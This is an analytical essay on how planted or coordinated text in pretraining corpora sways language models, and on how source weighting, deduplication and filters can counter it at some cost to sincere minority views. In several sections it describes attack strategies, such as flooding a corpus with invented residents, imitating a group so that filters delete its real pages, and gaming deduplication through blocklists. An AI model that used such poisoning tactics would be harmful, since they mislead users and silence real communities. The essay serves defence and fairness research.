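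A small religious community might meet two of these conditions. Its members may sincerely hold the same doctrine, teach it in the same words and write in a language few outsiders use. A model would easily learn their answer to a question about that doctrine, for the same reason it would learn a campaign's slogan. True statements are often consistent too, because people who check the same fact tend to report the same thing. Consistency is therefore poor evidence of either manipulation or truth.

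Sincere people who have never organised are at a disadvantage. Suppose a hundred real residents divide the blame for contamination roughly equally among twelve sources, while a firm invents a hundred residents who all blame a tannery that none of the real residents named. A model that matched these frequencies would give the tannery a probability of 0.5 and each of the real residents' explanations about 0.04. If the real residents had agreed on one explanation beforehand, it would also have a probability of 0.5.

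Whether a text names its real source may also matter. A church's website usually names the church, so a model can learn to associate the doctrine with the church's members without giving it as the default answer to everyone. The firm's pages claim to come from unconnected residents, so the model has no cue to associate their claims with the firm. Inauthentic text might therefore affect default answers more than the same amount of openly attributed text, though none of these experiments compared the two.

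## Giving sources different weights

Source weighting lets documents count for more or less in training according to their source. A developer who suspects that one firm wrote a hundred pages about the reservoir can reduce the pages' weight instead of deleting them. If the suspicion is wrong, the residents who wrote the pages lose less influence than they would have if the developer had deleted them.

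A developer can change how strongly each document affects the model during training, label documents with their source so the model can learn to treat sources differently, or have the model judge sources when it answers a question.

### Weights in the training loss

Ordinary pretraining treats every token alike. A weighted loss multiplies each token's contribution by the weight of its document:

loss = −Σ *w*(*d*) × log *p*(next token | preceding text)

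The sum covers every token in the corpus, and *w*(*d*) is the weight of the document *d* that contains the token. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary loss, and setting a document's weight to 0 removes it. A weight of 7 has roughly the same effect as showing the document seven times, which is what the Olmo 3 developers did with their best-scoring pages. If nothing else on the pages helps predict an answer, the probability that minimizes the loss is that answer's share of the total weight.

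When a text has *k* copies, the developer has to decide how much weight the whole cluster should have and divide that weight among the copies. The table compares three rules, using the letter that a hundred residents signed and the 850 reprints of the press release.

| Total weight of a cluster | Letter with 100 signers | Press release with 850 reprints | Effect of doubling the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
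| 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 + ln *k* | 5.6 | 7.7 | Adds 0.7 |
| *k* | 100 | 850 | Doubles the weight |

A total weight of 1 is suitable for judging whether the water is contaminated, unless some of the other 99 signers checked the claim. The effective number of sources would then be a better weight. For judging who believes what, a total weight of *k* is suitable for the letter but not for the press release.

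The logarithm is a compromise that gives a letter some credit for its signers but requires a campaign to multiply its copies by about 2.7 to gain each additional unit of weight. The resulting weight of 5.6 is not an estimate of how many independent sources the letter represents or a count of the people who agree with it.

The choice of rule can change which side has more weight. The next table shows the share of total weight given to pages calling the water contaminated, assuming that the remaining 50 pages calling the water safe are all separate texts.

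| Who wrote the 100 pages | Cluster weight 1 | Cluster weight 1 + ln *k* | Cluster weight *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, separately | 66% | 63% | 10% |
| Residents, as copies of one letter | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| A firm, in varied wording that no detector linked | 66% | 63% | 10% |

The top and bottom rows are identical because a rule for weighting clusters can't correct errors in the method that finds them. If the developer had other grounds for thinking there was a 50% chance that the firm wrote the pages, it could give each page a weight of 0.5. The share would then be about 50% under the first rule. This limits the damage from a wrong guess, but either real residents lose half their influence or the firm keeps half of its own.

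A developer can't use a single weight to answer both questions. But a developer who gave the letter a total weight of 1 could add the number of verified signers to the remaining copy, so that the model could learn that number.

### Training with source labels

Source labels also add information about a document to its text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a method called MeCo, in which each document began with its website's address for the first 90% of training. The loss covered only the document's own tokens, so the model could use the address without having to predict it. The last 10% of training left out the addresses so that the model would learn to work without them. A model trained without this final stage averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when given no addresses, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

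A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens with both stages of MeCo. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used a third less data.

The trained model's accuracy also changed with the web address in its prompt. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses could improve its scores, so a false label in a prompt can still affect the model.

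This does not show that the model had learned which sources to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7%. The benefit seems to come from knowing which documents come from the same source, and the names themselves seem to contribute little. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise what it learns by source, regardless of quality.

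They cite some indirect support for the first explanation. In an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, a model memorised more facts from invented biographies when each one began with a special marker and the rest of the training data was unrelated text. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the marker helped the model recognise a good source. But their data had only two artificial sources, and a source that helps a model predict text is not necessarily accurate. Krestnikov's models learned a consistent false rule as readily as the correct one, so a model might also learn to prioritise a campaign site that consistently repeated one story.

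Source labels are less useful when a question gives no hint of which source the answer should follow. A model that has learned what each source says still has to combine them:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(source | question) × P(answer | question, source)

The sum covers every source. If someone asks only "Is the reservoir safe?", the first factor depends largely on how much each source has written about reservoirs, so a campaign that published more pages would still have more influence. If the prompt names a laboratory, the model can answer as the laboratory would.

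Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source of unlabelled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of symbols generated by 32 artificial grammars. Some of the training strings had labels that revealed part or all of the grammar. The models then had to continue new, unlabelled strings.

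| Information in the training labels | Valid strings after a 5-symbol prompt | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of the grammar's five features | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five features | 0% | 74% | 83% |

After short prompts, the models trained with detailed labels could not infer which grammar applied, presumably because they had relied on the labels to identify it. After longer prompts, they did about as well as the unlabelled model or slightly better. Without labels, their average prediction loss was never lower than the unlabelled model's during training. The failure on short prompts might be a serious weakness, because most questions to a chatbot are short. But Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled strings throughout training, whereas MeCo ends with unlabelled text, which could reduce the problem. Later fine-tuning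 could also help.

A website's address is a crude label, because if the firm spread its residents over thirty sites, the model would learn about thirty separate sources. MeCo would help more if the developer replaced the thirty addresses with one label for the firm, but the developer would need to know who owns the sites.

### How models treat sources in a prompt

When a chatbot searches the web, the model receives the source along with the text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) examined how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters use information about sources. They gave the models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

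Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. All of them favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. In the reservoir dispute, models like these would probably favour a water authority over a resident before considering what either had measured.

This preference reversed when the social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once. Every model then favoured the user, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users had a similar effect, at 34 points, but when a single table named both users, the shift was only 6 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

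An instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with repeated tables as the original model gave without them. The training loss was

0.2 × *D*(original without repeats, new without repeats) + 0.8 × *D*(original without repeats, new with repeats)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second penalises any change due to repetition. They combined this training with a prompt to consider credibility.

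When a government table competed with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, which is 72.5% of its original size. When the government competed with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training examples had used only newspapers and individuals, so the remedy also worked on new kinds of source.

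The method assumes that the original preferences were worth keeping. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that companies can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutions that drown them out. A model trained this way could resist a campaign that repeats one complaint, but it could also give too little weight to residents whose separate observations were denied by their water authority.

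### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

A model that trusts newspapers over strangers may still be unable to tell a good newspaper from a bad one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans held a certain opinion in 1973. They then told the model that a particular news site had given a different figure and asked it to answer again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers measured reliability with a composite of published ratings.

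The size of the model's revision was only very weakly related to a site's reliability or popularity. The correlation was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites. The most recent model tested was GPT-5, so the latest models may differ.

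Part of the problem is that the models rate sites inaccurately. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the composite. The models also applied their own ratings only partly, with a correlation of 0.46 between those ratings and their revisions. Rating the sites first still raised the correlation between actual reliability and revision to 0.09.

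In media literacy tests, Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models were much better at ignoring an unreliable document when a reliable one contradicted it than when the unreliable one stood alone. This may explain why Schuster and colleagues found clear preferences between sources while Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost none. A government agency and an anonymous user are easy to rank when they disagree about something the model has never heard of, but it is harder to decide how far one news site's figure should change an answer the model has already given.

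Models also give more weight to sources that appear rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. Given that claim alone, the models identified the error at least 95% of the time, although they often missed a subtler one in another scenario. In the discussion, the impossible statistics still increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. A firm could exploit this by giving its invented residents precise but meaningless laboratory results.

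Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They concluded that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. That conclusion seems too harsh for some models. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting this source's estimate, the checklist lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28 and on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. The model became more sceptical overall, but it also began to distinguish the two.

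### Why repetition matters in some tests and not in others

Another experiment seems to contradict the finding that models are swayed by repetition. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models arithmetic problems along with up to eight copies of a message, supposedly from a software tool, that stated a wrong answer. The first copy had a very large effect, but the repeats added little. Compared with a single message, eight copies changed the average shift in log-odds by between −18% and +27%, depending on the model.

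In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) again found a strong effect when they asked models to choose between opposite answers to disputed questions.

| Test | Subject | Repeated material | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Invented people, buildings and events | One user's table, shown twice | 30 points on average |
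| Liu and colleagues | Disputed claims and questions | Four copies of one text | 9 to 52 points |
| Kawada and Kellis | Arithmetic | One tool's wrong answer, shown up to eight times | Little after the first message |

These results are probably compatible. A model can work out arithmetic itself and usually favours an answer before it sees the tool's message. Several identical messages in a row from one tool also look like one result. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, the models knew nothing about the subject and had little reason to prefer either of two claims, so an extra copy of one could easily decide the answer. Metales and colleagues' experiments with news about invented people also fit this pattern. However, the tests used different models and formats, and none of them varied these features one at a time.

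Kawada and Kellis also found that when a tool and a user gave the same wrong answer in different messages, the two together had more effect than either alone but less than the sum of their separate effects. Discounting the second message is reasonable if the two might have a common origin. But the models did not reliably discount messages according to who had actually sent them. They adopted a user's wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". As Kawada and Kellis point out, anyone who can write the text can claim the more trusted origin. A page by an invented resident could likewise cite an invented laboratory.

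Developers can limit the effect of repetition by grouping documents before the model sees them. Liu and colleagues propose giving each group of documents with a common origin a single entry that combines their content. The total evidence is then

*E* = Σ *a*(*G*), with |*a*(*G*)| ≤ *B*

where *a*(*G*) is the contribution of group *G* and *B* is the most that any group can contribute. This resembles giving each cluster a total weight of 1 in training, except that it keeps any additional facts in the copies. If the developer correctly grouped the firm's hundred pages, they could contribute no more than *B*.

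Grouping errors can harm either side. When Liu and colleagues split one source's text into four entries without changing the words, support for its position rose by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one entry reduced support for their position by 9 to 32 points. Part of this came from the format, and the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points when both versions had the same number of entries and the same length. In another test, with invented product reviews, some models responded in the opposite direction. The limit *B* therefore applies to the evidence the model receives and does not guarantee how the model will use it.

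### Who decides what a source deserves

All these methods need someone to decide which sources deserve more weight. That decision is circular if they give a source more weight because it agrees with the accepted answer, then use that weight to support the answer. A method can also be unfair without being circular, for example by giving all little-known sources a low weight.

Wikipedia's editors maintain a public list of sources they have discussed repeatedly, with verdicts that range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated" (generally not to be cited). These verdicts can be challenged. They are also partly circular, because editors consider whether other reliable sources cite a publication when they judge its reliability. Wikipedia can even become its own source, when a journalist copies an error from an article and an editor later cites the journalist's report to support it.

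Wikipedia's list of source ratings would almost certainly not include a fishing village's newsletter. Editors take a source's absence to mean only that it hasn't come up often enough, but a developer has to assign it some number, and a low default would penalise the newsletter for being obscure. Wikipedia also deliberately gives views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources and usually omits those held by a tiny minority. That may suit an encyclopedia, but a developer who used its ratings would also adopt part of that policy.

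Companies such as NewsGuard employ people to rate news sites on criteria like correcting errors and disclosing owners. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a composite of several such ratings, which broadly agreed with one another. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but raters who use similar criteria or rely on the same fact-checkers may amount to only a few independent sources. Rating a site on whether it corrects errors need not be circular, but a rater who marks down a site for rejecting the accepted answer to a contested question has already taken a side. Sites that hide their owners for safety would also lose points, and most personal blogs would have no rating.

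A developer might fill the gaps with a model's own ratings, but many would be wrong, since those ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with the composite. If the developer used them to weight the next model's training data, that model would learn more from the sources the previous model rated highly and might rate those sources even higher.

Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong and colleagues at Google proposed in 2015, judges a source by the accuracy of its facts instead of its reputation, so an obscure site with correct facts can score well. Software extracts simple claims from web pages, such as a person's nationality, and estimates which claims are true and which sources are accurate at the same time. Because these estimates depend on each other, they can create the same circularity that makes honest dissenters look like copiers.

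Suppose a residents' website answers ten questions about the town. It agrees with most other sites on six ordinary matters, such as street names and meeting dates, and disagrees on four about the water. If the method treats the majority's answers as correct, the site scores 60% for accuracy, and that low score then counts against it on the water. If a developer calculates accuracy only from the six undisputed questions, the site scores 100% and the circularity disappears. This still assumes that a site that gets meeting dates right is also reliable about water. A patient firm could exploit that assumption by publishing accurate local news for years, much as the most successful falsifiers in Dong and colleagues' earlier simulation were right about almost everything else. A small group that writes only about things nobody else has recorded could not build a score this way.

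X's Community Notes system looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its basic model predicts how a user will rate a note:

predicted rating = average + user's leniency + note's general appeal + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates all of these quantities from past ratings. Viewpoints are positions on a scale that typically separates the main political camps. The product at the end accounts for support that raters give because they share the note's viewpoint. The remaining support is the note's general appeal, and X shows the note if that appeal is high enough.

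In a simplified case, two equal camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the average rating is 0.5. If 90% of one camp and 10% of the other find a note helpful, its viewpoint is 0.4 and its general appeal is 0. If 70% of both camps find another note helpful, its viewpoint is 0 and its general appeal is 0.2. The second note ranks higher, even though the first has stronger support within one camp.

Giving more weight to material that raters from opposing camps both accept avoids the most direct circularity, because nobody has to decide in advance which side is right. But this method measures acceptance rather than truth, and both camps may accept a claim because they read the same press release. An organised group could also create accounts that imitate raters from each camp. Since people can't rate billions of web pages, a developer would probably have to train a program to predict their ratings,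 which would introduce further errors.

The method works badly for a view that only one small group holds. Suppose the villagers make up 2% of raters and all find a note about dead fish helpful, while only 10% of each main camp agrees. The note's general appeal would be about −0.4, whether or not the villagers were right. Both camps reject the note, so the system has no disagreement between them to correct for. But the score measures how other people responded to the villagers' view, so a low score is not a reason to give the villagers' page less weight when the developer wants the model to learn what they believe.

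## Whether filters can spare sincere minority views

Unlike source weighting, filtering removes a suspected page from the corpus altogether. A sincere document that a filter wrongly marks as manipulation is a false positive, and false positives do the most harm when they fall on people whose views are already rare. One argument holds that this is unavoidable:

1. A filter can act only on features that a developer can observe, such as wording, web addresses and dates. Nobody can observe sincerity.
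2. Sincere minorities often share these features with campaigns. They may have few sources, common wording, anonymous authors, new websites and no institution behind them.
3. Manipulated documents are a small share of most corpora, so even a low error rate among sincere documents produces many false positives.
4. Therefore, a filter that catches most manipulation will also remove a lot of sincere text, and minorities will lose a disproportionate amount.

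The argument shows that any filter strong enough to catch most manipulation will remove some sincere text. Its claim about minorities is weaker, because whose sincere text is removed most depends on the features a developer chooses for the filter.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose 1% of a million documents are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the sincere ones. Removing every flagged document would remove 9,000 manipulated documents and 19,800 sincere ones, so more than two-thirds of the removed documents would be sincere.

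If the errors were spread evenly, every view would lose 2% of its text, which would hardly matter. But suppose half the errors fall on a single view that appears in 50,000 sincere documents.

| | Sincere documents | Wrongly removed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority view | 50,000 | 9,900 | 19.8% |
| Everything else | 940,000 | 9,900 | 1.1% |

The view's share of the sincere text falls from 5.1% to 4.1%, and a model would probably still learn that some people hold it. A rarer view could nearly disappear. If it appeared in only 12,000 documents, the same 9,900 errors would remove 83% of them.

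The amount of manipulation affects this calculation less than the argument suggests. A filter is less worthwhile when manipulation is rare, but no less fair. If 10% of the documents were manipulated, the same detector would remove 90,000 planted documents and 18,000 sincere ones, so only one removed document in six would be sincere. But if the detector's error rates stayed the same, each sincere document would still face the same risk of removal, and the minority view would still lose about a fifth of its text.

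Manipulation may not be rare in every language, either. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which links web crawls to a list of outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. This shows that assuming a single rate, such as 1%, is unsafe for a corpus in many languages, although the figure does not measure covert manipulation because much of the material is openly published.

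### How far minorities resemble campaigns

Text alone doesn't show whether its author is sincere, but deception sometimes leaves evidence that honest writing doesn't, such as names copied from stolen records. A filter that acted only on such evidence would have few false positives, but it would miss most campaigns because a corpus rarely contains it. To catch more, developers have to rely on weaker signs, which are often present in honest people's writing too.

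People with sincere minority views can resemble coordinated manipulators. Searches for coordinated accounts have turned up advocacy groups and religious communities, and formulas for detecting copying can misclassify dissenters as copiers. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) described activists as typically coordinated but authentic.

But some groups that look like campaigns are powerful. The classifier built by Vargas and colleagues, for example, wrongly flagged legislators. A group can therefore be wrongly flagged because it is organised, whether or not its views are rare.

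Vargas and colleagues also examined the ten days on which their classifier most often mistook a genuine community for a campaign. Three coincided with major political events. On the other seven, the communities had shown relatively little coordinated activity, so the classifier had less evidence to use. A small group that posts rarely could be misclassified for the same reason.

Other features did help separate minorities from campaigns. When many members of a group retweeted one another over a week, the classifier tended to treat the group as genuine. When many accounts posted the same link within a minute of each other, it tended to treat them as a campaign. Minorities and campaigns therefore overlap more on some features than on others, and a developer can choose features on which they overlap less.

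### What existing filters have removed

Researchers have mostly measured the side effects of filters for offensive or low-quality text. The best-known case is C4, a widely used training dataset whose creators discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) restored the discarded pages and compared the two versions. Only 31% of the excluded documents they sampled fell into groups of largely sexual pages. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

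The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues assigned these dialects with a program trained on tweets, so some labels are probably wrong, but mislabeling is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

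The same word list is still a problem for text about transgender people. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A different list, of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of other people.

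Stranisci and colleagues then asked two students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the material that the filters flagged. For 54 sentences, one reason to keep them was that removal would lose a political viewpoint. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% does not estimate how often filters are wrong in general. The students also disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

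Quality classifiers cause different losses because they favour a style instead of penalising particular words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers and found that articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. Doubling local house prices, for example, raised the average score by one percentage point, and all the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

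Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on most of the quality filters. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages also contained text in another language.

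One result from Lucy and colleagues counts against the argument from shared features. Individuals did better than organisations under every filter, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, often with lists of products. So lacking an institution is not always a disadvantage, at least for people who write in full sentences on their own sites.

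Different filters can harm opposite groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to the same web pages and counted the named people each one removed. Word lists and toxicity classifiers usually removed women more often, though most gaps were under one percentage point. Quality classifiers removed men more often, and by a wider margin.

| Filter | Lost more | Lost less |
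|---|---|---|
| C4's word list, whole documents (Dodge and colleagues) | African American English, 42% | White-aligned English, 6.2% |
| The same list, single sentences (Stranisci and Hardmeier) | Mentions of Western women, 4.2% | Mentions of Western men, 2.3% |
| Classifier favouring popular web articles (Stranisci and Hardmeier) | Mentions of Western men, 44.6% | Mentions of Western women, 33.1% |
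| Rules on length, symbols and repetition (Lucy and colleagues) | Organisations' pages, 28.3% | Individuals' pages, 25.9% |

The text that survives may also misrepresent a group. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Human judges then read C4 documents with features of African American Language and thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-written, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. A developer who counted only the surviving documents would overestimate how much of the group's own writing remained.

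### What these studies imply for manipulation filters

We can't use these error rates to estimate how often a manipulation filter would remove a sincere minority view, because the filters weren't designed to detect manipulation and the groups in the studies differ in dialect, gender, occupation or location, not in opinion. A manipulation filter's errors would probably arise in the same way, though. When a developer uses a sign that is easy to detect in place of what matters, the errors affect honest people who happen to show that sign.

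C4's word list removed African American English at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned English. If a manipulation filter with 19,800 false positives had error rates in that ratio, the minority view in the earlier example would lose about 10% of its text and everyone else would lose about 1.5%. The 20% loss assumed above is about twice as large, though a filter that relied on a badly chosen sign of manipulation could produce it.

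These filters also provide little protection against manipulation. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter scores of news sites that fact-checkers rated highly and those of sites they rated poorly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that much planted text survives the usual filtering. A developer who relies on quality filters may lose sincere minority text and keep well-written propaganda.

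It is less clear how much the lost text changes a finished model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared stances on eight policy issues in training data and in the resulting models, and found a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation does not prove that the data caused the models' stances, but it fits the evidence that models learn from how often things appear in their training data. The paper also found that corpora filtered differently had similar politics overall, which suggests that moderate changes in filtering do not alter the general balance much. However, such an overall measure would probably not register the loss of a view held by one person in a hundred.

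### What minorities lose without a filter

Leaving manipulation in a corpus can also drown out sincere views. Suppose a village has written 100 pages about its reservoir, and a firm has planted 900 pages contradicting them. A filter catches 90% of the planted pages and wrongly removes 20% of the villagers' pages. That leaves 80 pages by the villagers and 90 by the firm, so the villagers' share of pages about the reservoir rises from 10% to 47%. They would be better represented with this unfair filter than with none, although they would lose representation relative to other sincere groups if the filter removed a smaller share of those groups' pages.

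The suppression of the #MahsaAmini movement shows why people want such filters and why they might not help. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died after Iran's morality police arrested her for breaking the country's hijab rules. Protests followed in the streets and on Twitter, and government supporters tried to drown out or discredit the protesters.

Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *It is not all automated and false*, studied 78,088 popular Persian tweets from the first two months. They identified 1,388 accounts on the government's side and read all 6,170 tweets from those accounts in the sample. They judged about 84% of the accounts probably not coordinated, and only 4% were fake. Many of the 1,388 accounts belonged to identifiable people.

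The most common tactic was incivility, at almost 40%, while false information made up 8.4%. Government supporters replaced "life" in the slogan "Woman, life, liberty" with a similar-sounding Persian word for debauchery. They called the protests riots, described women who took part as prostitutes, and threatened protesters with arrest or death. Of the tweets whose aim the researchers classified, more than half were meant to redirect the debate, for example towards foreign governments.

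A filter for fake accounts or false claims would have missed most of this. Text matching would have missed some of the rest, because Kermani and colleagues found people expressing the same idea, such as a call to recite a religious blessing, in different words. They call this "idea astroturfing" and think that much of the activity was organised, perhaps by a state that can reward its employees for taking part. If the state directed employees to pose as ordinary citizens, their posts were inauthentic even under real names, but if the posters acted on their own convictions, the posts were sincere, though often abusive. A developer might still exclude threats and insults because they are abusive, even if they are sincere.

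The study covers only tweets with more than 1,000 likes in a day, so it would have missed automated accounts that few people noticed. It also describes attempts at suppression but doesn't measure whether protesters posted less as a result. The protesters may not have been a minority in Iran, though they had far less power than the government.

### Imitation aimed at the filter

A filter can become a way to silence people. Kermani and colleagues raise the possibility, which they did not test, that the Iranian government ran fake accounts posing as its opponents to divide them. Someone hostile to a group could similarly impersonate it in training data, so crudely that a filter learns to remove the group's real text.

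Suppose the village's 100 real pages share certain phrases about dead fish and sick children. The firm publishes 900 spam pages with the same phrases and lets investigators discover that they are fake. Now 90% of the pages with those phrases are spam, so a classifier that relies on wording will give each real page a 90% probability of being manipulation. A developer who removes every page above 80% will delete all the villagers' pages along with the spam, which is what the firm wanted.

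Deduplication could allow an easier version of this attack. If a developer keeps only the most recently crawled copy of each document, the firm can repost the villagers' letter on a site it expects developers to block. Deduplication then keeps the firm's copy, and the blocklist removes it. A developer can prevent this by applying the blocklist before removing duplicates.

These attacks are hypothetical, but the imitations of African American Language in C4 show that a corpus can contain as much imitation of a group as genuine writing by its members, even when nobody is trying to mislead a filter. A developer who treats a group's style as a sign of manipulation gives the group's opponents a reason to copy that style.

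### Remedies and their costs

The most important safeguard is to remove text based on evidence that its writers deceived readers, regardless of the opinion it expresses. This leaves a lot of manipulation in the training data.

Judging documents by their content can catch propaganda narratives that lists of deceptive sites miss, but it doesn't distinguish sincere believers from paid operators. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported recurring narratives of Russian propaganda. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the supporting documents because mainstream sites also carried these narratives. Such labels are useful for measuring how far a narrative has spread, but they are unsafe as the only ground for removing documents.

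Removing duplicates but keeping one copy is a milder measure, because every distinct text survives. However, it loses track of how many people signed a shared letter unless the developer records the number or weights the remaining copy accordingly, and it does not catch reworded campaigns.

Requiring two kinds of evidence sharply reduces false positives. Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first, and the two tests' errors are unrelated within each group. The filter removes a document only if both tests flag it.

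| Rule | Planted documents removed | Minority view's sincere documents removed | Other sincere documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Two tests | 8,100 | 1,960 | 104 |

The minority view now loses only 3.9% of its text, but 900 more planted documents remain in the corpus. The errors have also become more unequal, with 95% falling on the minority. The benefit largely disappears if both tests respond to the same habit. For example, parishioners who repeat their minister's words and link to the parish newsletter could fail a wording test and a shared-link test for the same reason. Combining a wording test with a check on who owns the websites would be safer.

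A developer could also guarantee each view a minimum. In the one-test example, keeping 95% of the minority view's sincere documents would mean restoring 7,400 of them. If the campaign had promoted the same view, its 9,000 removed documents would be mixed in with the 9,900 sincere ones. Restoring documents at random until 7,400 sincere ones were back would also restore about 6,700 planted ones. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a separate view, and a firm could invent one to receive the guarantee. The minimum works better if the developer restores the documents with the best evidence of a real author, but that favours people who can safely identify themselves.

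Applying the same rule to both sides prevents a developer from examining only the opinions it dislikes. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes a rare case of a filter meant specifically for propaganda. The model's developers blocked known propaganda sites in every language but removed certain topics only from the Russian-language data. They argue that Russian text on these topics is likely to reflect one state-approved view because the law suppresses the alternatives.

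They identify a real distortion, but a rule based on language and topic treats a state newspaper and an exile who criticises it in Russian the same way, even though the exile belongs to the minority that the state tries to silence. Blocking only the propaganda sites would have spared most exiles, but it would have left in any propaganda that other sites had copied. Extending the topic rule to every language in which a government suppresses dissent would be more even-handed, but it would remove far more text from languages that have little to begin with.

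Applying the same rule to everyone can affect groups unequally. The single word list used to filter C4 removed very different shares of text in different dialects. A developer could set a separate threshold for each group so that sincere authors face the same risk of removal, but planted text from some groups would then pass more easily. Unequal removal rates don't prove that a filter is biased, because one side may have run more manipulation campaigns.

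To find out whether a filter is fair, a developer needs an audit that tests it on documents of known origin. For each view, the auditor would collect texts by real people and texts from exposed campaigns, matched for subject, length, style and kind of website. The auditor would compare how much sincere text the filter removes for each view and how much planted text it catches. Vargas and colleagues did something similar with accounts, comparing those in campaigns with those of legislators and academics, who also coordinate.

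Such an audit can be fairly small. If a filter flags 10 of 500 sincere documents expressing a view, its true error rate for that view is probably between 1.1% and 3.6%. If it were removing 20% of the view's text, it would flag about 100 of the 500, too many to attribute to chance. Detecting smaller differences would require larger samples.

The main expense is finding sincere texts and confirming who wrote them. Confirming authorship can endanger writers who need anonymity, but an audit that leaves them out will miss errors that affect them. The audit may also overstate how well the filter detects new campaigns, because the planted texts come only from known ones.

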